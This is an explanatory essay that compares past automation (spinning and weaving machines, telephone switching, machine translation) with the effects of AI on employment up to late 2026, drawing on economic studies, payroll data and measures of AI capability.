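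Growing demand delayed the fall in the official job count, even though machines were already taking work. Frey estimates that without machine translation, the number of American translators and interpreters would have grown by about 4.7% a year between 2010 and 2023. It grew by about 2.3% a year, so software was removing roughly 2.3% of the jobs each year. The total would have fallen only if software had removed more than about 4.5% a year. Exports of cotton cloth similarly hid the effect of power looms on the number of handloom weavers.

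The delay is shorter when customers accept lower quality, which is probably why even the phrase-based translation software of the early 2010s seems to have reduced hiring.

Software avoids almost all of the physical delays. A translation agency does not need a water wheel, a new building or a mechanic to start using a better system, and an improvement can reach customers everywhere on the same day. AT&T had to change its exchanges one at a time and put a new telephone in every home. The other delays remain, however easy the program is to install. A hospital that wants to replace its translators still has to decide who checks the leaflets and who is liable for an error, and find out whether the regulator will object.

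### The telephone exchanges

In 1920, about 2% of working American women were telephone operators, and among young, white, American-born women the share was 4%. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. Mechanical switching let callers connect themselves by turning a dial, and the changeover from operators to dialing took a few minutes.

Cities switched to dial telephones on different dates, so researchers have a comparison group, which they lack for hand spinners. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross collected these dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages, and combined them with census records for 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people. Of these, 261 switched before the 1940 census. The study compares changes over time in those cities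 with changes in the remaining cities, a method called difference-in-differences, and accounts for larger cities tending to automate first.

The number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city changed over. The machines were almost certainly responsible, because employment had followed similar trends beforehand in the cities that changed over and those they were compared with.

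To find out what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow women who changed their names when they married. They used family trees that people had posted on a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

Ten years later, women whose exchange had closed were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among those still working, about one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change, and their occupations typically paid 5% to 6% less than those of operators in cities that had not automated. These may be underestimates. People mostly post their own ancestors' family trees, so the data probably include too few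 women who never had children, and those women may have depended most on their jobs. The study adjusts for observable differences, but others may remain.

A government survey from the time reported on 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had found work elsewhere, and 27 had done neither.

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better, and were about as likely to have a job as young women in other cities. More of them became typists and secretaries, for about the same pay as switchboard operators, and more of them, mainly the youngest, worked in restaurants for less. Most of the extra secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, so Feigenbaum and Gross interpret it as new work.

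This is some of the best evidence that new work can appear quickly, but it is imprecise. Automation removed operator jobs equal in number to 0.66% of all young women in these cities. The estimated effect on young women's overall employment is almost zero, but the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, so their employment may still have fallen by the full 0.66 points. Wages did not clearly fall either, though the study might not have detected a change of up to 10%.

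The operators' experience supports the view that the oldest workers in a trade suffer most, as the handloom weavers did. It is a weaker guide to what happened to hand spinners, because spinning employed 8% of the British population, while switchboards employed a few per cent of young women at a time when offices were hiring. Up to 40% of operators also left each year, so much of the loss fell on women who had not yet been hired.

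### Do job losses come in recessions?

The Economist predicts that if AI disrupts employment, the disruption will appear in a recession. Companies under pressure make changes they had put off, and weak firms close. When business recovers, the survivors find they can manage with fewer people.

The main evidence comes from *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), in which the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that essentially all of the recent decline in routine jobs in the US happened during downturns. Routine jobs follow set procedures, such as assembly-line work or bookkeeping. These jobs used to come back after a recession, but since about 1990 they mostly have not.

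A separate study, *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, supports this. It sorted American occupations by how their employment rose and fell between 1976 and 2013, which produced two groups that roughly match routine and non-routine work. The pattern in both groups changed around 1990. Without that change, employment would have recovered significantly more strongly after the next three recessions.

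Neither study proves that machines were the cause. Many routine jobs are in manufacturing, which shrinks in every recession and was also losing work to imports. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested the explanation in other rich countries and found that industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, regained jobs no more slowly than others after recent recessions. If technology were the main reason, the same pattern should have appeared outside the US.

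AT&T installed less automatic switching equipment in its telephone exchanges during the Great Depression, because the machines cost money and it had less reason to expand. But in the cities where the Depression was worst, young women's employment did fall after the local exchange was automated. A recession can therefore slow automation and still make lost jobs harder to replace. Software needs much less investment, so a recession may delay it less.

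Job losses do not only happen in recessions, however. Many telephone operators lost their jobs in the boom of the 1920s, and the number of American translators fell between 2023 and 2025 while the economy was growing. Translators could already see AI's effect in their rates, although The Economist thinks nobody will know much about how AI affects jobs until the next downturn.

### What these delays can predict

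These four cases are too few to give a reliable number of years, and even for a single case the number varies widely depending on where one starts counting.

People also remember these cases because a machine succeeded and many workers suffered. The list leaves out inventions that failed or that took over a task without costing jobs, so it cannot show how often a new machine leads to job losses. Feigenbaum and Gross likewise chose to study telephone operators partly because the change was so large and abrupt.

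It is harder to say whether famous cases make the delay look too long or too short. Machines that have not yet cost any jobs have no delay to measure, even if they were invented long ago, and leaving them out makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. But historians may also overlook small trades that disappeared within a few years, and including those would lower the average.

The cases are more useful for forecasts that depend on a particular obstacle being overcome. In 1800 the power loom still needed a better way to prepare the warp, and a manufacturer who knew this could have expected trouble for hand weavers once somebody found one. In 2018 machine translation still worked one sentence at a time, and a translator could have asked what would happen to her work when it could handle whole documents, though neither she nor the manufacturer could have predicted the year.

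Forecasters also shouldn't assume that a slow national change gives individual workers time to prepare. AT&T took almost 60 years to replace its operators across the United States, but the exchange in Lawrence was automated 14 years before the one in Lowell, and in each town the change took minutes.

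## Is AI too fast or too general for these comparisons to hold?

AI is improving much faster than looms or early translation software did, and it can do part of the work in most people's jobs. The two episodes would be poor guides if AI also learned the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. American employment figures do not show this happening yet. By mid-2026 employment among young people had weakened in the occupations most exposed to AI, but total employment had not fallen much, and economists disagree about how much of the weakening is due to AI.

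### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

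A task length that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold each year. At that rate, models would go from 27-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, roughly a year of full-time work, in 22 months. Spinning machines took seventy years to raise output per worker a hundredfold. Task length and output per worker are different measures, but the gap in pace is very large.

Unlike power looms, AI also helps to improve itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a separate report in which METR estimated that models at the AI company Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's help with the research probably explains most of the acceleration.

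But progress seems to be slower on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when software can check them, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that the speed-up since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check.

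Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's graph of task lengths is popular online, often with the suggestion that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers. The graph alone cannot support that prediction, because employers need systems that succeed much more than half the time, and most office work is not software engineering.

### How fast AI is spreading

People can use AI on the phones and computers they already have. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, researchers from the Budget Lab at Yale compare getting a new AI capability to flipping a light switch.

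Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare the spread of AI with that of earlier technologies, starting each from its first usable product. These are the shares of employed American adults who used each one at work:

| Technology | Starting point | Use at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1977, first mass-market models | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | 1995, opening to commercial use | 26% after 5 years, 42% after 6 |
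| Generative AI | 2019, GPT-2 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

Electricity spread even more slowly. A power line from Niagara Falls began supplying Buffalo in 1896, but eight years later electric motors provided only about a tenth of the power in American factories.

On this comparison AI has spread about as fast as the internet, but that depends on counting from GPT-2, an early text generator that hardly anyone used at work. If we count from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, AI reached 45% of workers in about three and a half years, while the internet took six years to reach 42%. That would make AI the fastest of the four, but not by enough to make the comparison useless.

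Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than their employees. In October 2026, 24% of American employers said they used AI in any part of the business, up from 17% a year earlier. The Yale researchers attribute the delay to worries about privacy, security and legal liability, which are most serious in fields such as medicine, law and finance. They also found that about half of the use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot helped people with their work, whereas business customers who built Claude into their own software used it to automate work in 77% of tasks. How businesses use AI may therefore be a better guide to future job losses than the share of people who use it.

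### Where displaced workers could go

When a machine takes over one occupation, workers can still turn to others. Some hand spinners became weavers, and in American towns where the telephone exchange was automated, young women became secretaries instead of operators. AI could take over several of these alternatives at once. Esposito and Zhang cite an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers, and at least half of the tasks done by about 19%. Hand spinning, by comparison, employed 8% of the British population.

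Translators who lost work to Google's neural system in 2017 could retrain as copywriters or move into customer support, but language models can now do much of those jobs too.

The same problem applies to jobs that do not exist yet. In the past, new work employed people because machines could not do it. A business that invents a new service in 2030 might train an AI system to provide it before hiring anybody. People might still do the work first, while there are few examples for a system to learn from, but that period could be short given how fast models are improving.

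### Workers and horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief wrote that people would become less important in production in the same way that horses had, first gradually and then almost completely. The number of horses and mules in America kept growing through the nineteenth century and passed 20 million by 1900, because railways brought more goods to carry to and from the stations. Engines later took over the animals' remaining work, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

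Two centuries of rising employment don't prove that employment will keep rising, as Leontief's comparison with horses shows. An observer in 1900 could have pointed to a century in which new technology had always created more work for horses.

The usual reply is that people are more adaptable than horses. A horse can do little besides pull and carry, while a displaced weaver can learn to repair engines. This reply holds up well against any machine that does a limited range of tasks, but it is weaker against a system that can also learn the new task, and learn it faster than the weaver.

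A second reply relies on comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 reports or 20 lesson plans, and a person can produce one of either in an hour. The AI is better at both. But for each lesson plan it writes, it could have written five reports, while a person who writes a lesson plan gives up only one. The economy therefore produces the most if people write lesson plans and the AI writes reports.

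This shows that people could always find something useful to do, but not that they could live on the pay. If an hour of computing costs $10, the AI can write a lesson plan for 50 cents, so nobody will pay a person more than that for the hour it takes them to write one. If computing is scarce and costs $400 an hour, the person can earn $20. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but the work they could still do no longer paid for their feed.

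The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee added two other replies in 2015. People want other people to provide some services, such as care, teaching and live performance. And unlike horses, people can vote and own property, so they can claim a share of what the machines produce. Demand for human services could keep many people in work, though nobody knows how many. Voting and owning property protect incomes more than jobs, since people can live on dividends or government payments without having a job.

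### How quickly new work has appeared

David Autor and colleagues compared lists of job titles from eight decades of the American census. They estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles missing from the 1940 list, according to Esposito and Zhang.

This is the best evidence that new work can replace old work on a large scale, and it also shows how long that took. Sixty per cent over 78 years averages about 0.8 percentage points a year. If AI displaced workers much faster than that, new work would have to appear faster than it did on average during the computer age.

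Researchers disagree about how the pace of new work changed between the 1980s and 1990s, and their figures are too uncertain to show how long new work takes to follow a new technology. In Autor and colleagues' data, jobs first recorded in the 1980s made up 3.8% of employment in 1990, and jobs first recorded in the 1990s made up 11.4% in 2000. That rise looks like a delayed response to the personal computer. The economist Jeffrey Lin used different lists of job titles and found that the share fell, from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

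Some new work already comes from AI. Esposito and Zhang cite a company that pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, to write and evaluate material for training AI systems. Both researchers work for micro1, which recruits people for this kind of work, so they have an interest in its future. They acknowledge the numbers are still small compared with total employment. The work also may not last, because the contractors are helping to improve systems that could later do without them.

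### Why job losses may show up first

Esposito and Zhang argue that a new technology reduces jobs in existing businesses before it creates jobs in new ones. An established software company already has customers sending it questions. If AI can answer them, the company can soon manage with fewer support staff. Someone who uses AI to start a software company may have a working product in a week, but she still has to find customers and prove that the product is reliable before she hires anyone.

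They look for this pattern in the spread of computers between 1978 and 1998. Firms that first hired employees in 1978 or later provided 42% of all payroll jobs by 1998, while employment in older firms fell by 5.7 million. But new firms don't necessarily create new kinds of work. A restaurant that opened in 1985 counts as a new firm even if its cooks and waiters did the same work as those before them.

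Their comparison between industries is more relevant. They ranked 84 industries by how exposed their jobs were to new automation patents. By 1982, existing firms in more exposed industries had lost significantly more jobs. The gains at newer firms came later, but by 1998 the margin of error was larger than the estimated gain. This is fairly good evidence that losses came first, but weak evidence that new firms then made up for them.

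Esposito and Zhang also built a mathematical model in which AI becomes 50% more efficient and starting a new project becomes easier. The effect on paid hours depends heavily on how quickly the improvement reaches businesses:

| Time for the efficiency gain to spread | Largest fall in paid hours |
|---|---|
| Immediate | 4.6% |
| Two years | 1.1% to 1.9% |
| Seven years | 0.2% |

The two-year figures assume that existing firms are slow to expand. In the seven-year case, hours recover after about seven years and end up slightly higher than before. If people choose more leisure as they get richer, hours can still be about half a per cent lower after 15 years.

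The model supports the worry that AI may be too fast, because the same improvement does about twenty times as much temporary damage when it arrives all at once. The model is less useful for judging whether AI is too general, because in it AI improves only once, people still have to check its work, and new products need human staff. It therefore cannot show what happens if AI keeps improving until it can do the new jobs.

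### Bottlenecks in software

AI should have changed output most in software by now, because programmers adopted it early and models are especially good at code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. It matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

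With all the tools combined, including agents that work on their own, the number of lines of code rose more than seventeenfold, and developers saved 180% more sets of changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions.

Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck. Somebody still has to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights for AI output (A) and human effort (H), is

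output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten instead raises it by 26%, and making A unlimited adds hardly anything more, so people limit the final output however fast AI gets at writing code.

This is strong evidence that impressive results on single tasks can overstate AI's effect on an industry. Programmers could still lose jobs, though. If each developer releases 30% more, 23% fewer developers can produce the same number of releases, so demand has to grow to keep everyone employed. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main app stores, but total use of new apps did not rise. The study leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where demand may be growing faster.

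Bottlenecks can also move. Code-completion tools helped only with writing code, while newer agents can prepare whole sets of changes for review. If a later system reviews and releases code reliably, the human part of the formula will shrink, and the estimate of 0.25 will no longer describe the work.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence about AI and US employment comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect.

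Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, this shortfall was 15%. Older workers in exposed occupations had no similar shortfall.

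Employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than dismissed more of them. Young workers left or lost jobs exposed to AI less often than before, but hiring of young workers fell even more. Employment fell most in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and it did not generally fall where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay changed little, though the data leave out bonuses and shares.

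The 19% may overstate the loss even if AI caused all of it. A young graduate who cannot find a job in an exposed occupation may take one in a less exposed occupation, which lowers employment in the first and raises it in the second.

A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), avoids part of this problem by grouping graduates by what they studied. New graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and their initial earnings were 13% lower, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s seem to have done better, since they were about as likely to have a job as women elsewhere.

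### Did AI cause the gap?

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. Critics of the Stanford research have suggested that rising interest rates hurt them more, or that remote work made companies less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018:

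| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains a little. Education explains about half, and after adjusting for all three, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that education may be one of the reasons AI affects these jobs, because models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books. If so, adjusting for education hides part of AI's effect. But if the pandemic harmed students' education, or graduates' jobs were declining for other reasons, the smaller, adjusted gap is closer to the truth.

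The exposed occupations were also declining relative to the others before ChatGPT, after doing unusually well early in the pandemic. By November 2022 they were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position, and then they kept falling for more than three years. A return to normal can explain the decline before November 2022, but not the decline after it.

A bigger problem is that the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey's margin of error runs from a 5.5-point gap to a small advantage for exposed workers, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Large firms are overrepresented among ADP's customers, and the study follows only firms that survived. The decline in beginners'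 jobs may be real but much smaller nationally than 19%.

By contrast, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment company Apollo, compared 321 occupations in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* and found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in those that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. They estimated that it fell by 24.3% among service workers, while top earners were not significantly affected. People mainly used AI for coding and writing, so something else was probably slowing service workers' pay.

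### Weak evidence and evidence of no effect

To look for a broader effect, the Yale researchers measured how much the mix of occupations changed in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release and compared it with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, but the acceleration began before it. Their October 2026 update still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

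This does not contradict the Stanford study. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of employees in the ADP data, and about 57% of them were in the more exposed occupations. Even if AI caused the entire gap of 21 percentage points, the missing jobs would equal about 12% of young workers' employment, or at most 1.2% of total employment. A measure of the whole economy could easily miss a change that small, and the Yale researchers say their method might miss small effects but would detect a major disruption.

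Esposito and Zhang's data on 72 industries have a similar limit. By early 2026, existing workplaces in industries more exposed to language models had lost slightly more jobs than those in less exposed industries, but the margin of error was more than three times the difference. The figures are therefore consistent with both a moderate loss of jobs and no loss. Esposito and Zhang admit that their model of slow adoption predicts the same result they would expect if AI had no effect.

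A study of Denmark is better evidence that AI had little effect, at least at first. Esposito and Zhang report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used government records and got estimates close to zero, precise enough to rule out an effect of more than 2% on earnings or hours two years after adoption. But the study covers early chatbots in one small country and cannot rule out effects from the AI agents that came later.

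AI can also reduce demand for one group of workers within a firm while the firm grows. Hampole, Papanikolaou, Schmidt and Seegmiller found this pattern in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), which covers 2010 to 2023. Firms that used AI needed relatively fewer people in exposed occupations, but they became more productive and hired more people overall. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Workers whose jobs were only partly exposed did better, because they could spend more time on the tasks AI could not do. Most of the data predate ChatGPT, though, so the study mainly concerns earlier, narrower AI.

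Company announcements are the weakest evidence. American employers blamed AI for 55,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, 4.5% of the total. Even this may be too many, according to Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, because an executive who hired too many people would rather tell investors that the company is adopting AI (Rogelberg 2026, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*). Gimbel also thinks hard times can speed up automation, but her example of mill owners rushing to buy power looms during the Napoleonic Wars is not a good one, because Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813.

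The newest official figures are weak but hard to interpret. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and the government removed 78,000 jobs from its figures for the previous two months, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Yet unemployment fell to 4.0% because people left the workforce, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Hourly pay rose by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so real wages fell.

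None of this shows that AI is the cause. Retirement and lower immigration also shrink the workforce, and spending on AI helped factories add 13,000 jobs that month. But low unemployment doesn't prove that nobody has lost work to AI. People who stop looking for a job no longer count as unemployed, much as British hand spinners who lost their work mostly left no trace in the records.

### Are translators an early sign?

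Translation is one of the jobs closest to what a language model does. A translator receives one text and produces another, and companies had millions of human translations to train their systems on. The design behind today's chatbots was first used for translation. Many translators also work freelance, and freelancers are easier to replace than employees.

Most jobs do not have all of these features. A nurse writes notes, but the notes are a small part of the job and a hospital cannot buy them separately. On the freelance platform where translators lost work after ChatGPT's release, web developers gained work. So translators are a poor guide to what will happen to the average worker.

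Translators may be a good guide to a smaller group of workers. Copywriters, illustrators and some programmers also deliver a finished file to a client who may care little how they made it. The Yale researchers mention translators and writers as possible early signs of wider disruption, but did not study either group.

The current losses in other occupations only partly resemble those in translation. In both cases, beginners struggle to get the work they used to learn from. But freelance translators' rates fell sharply, and experienced translators on one platform lost more work than newer ones. In the ADP data, by contrast, experienced workers have kept their jobs and base pay has held steady. The difference may be because most people in the ADP data are full-time employees, and employers cannot easily cut their pay from one project to the next. Data on employees could therefore miss losses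 among freelancers in the same occupations.

The translators' history is also a reason not to be too reassured by the latest employment figures. Five years after Google introduced neural translation, the official count of American translators was slightly higher than before. By November 2026, ChatGPT had been available for only four years. Translators also had an advantage that workers displaced today may lack, because the software that took their work in 2016 could do little except translate.
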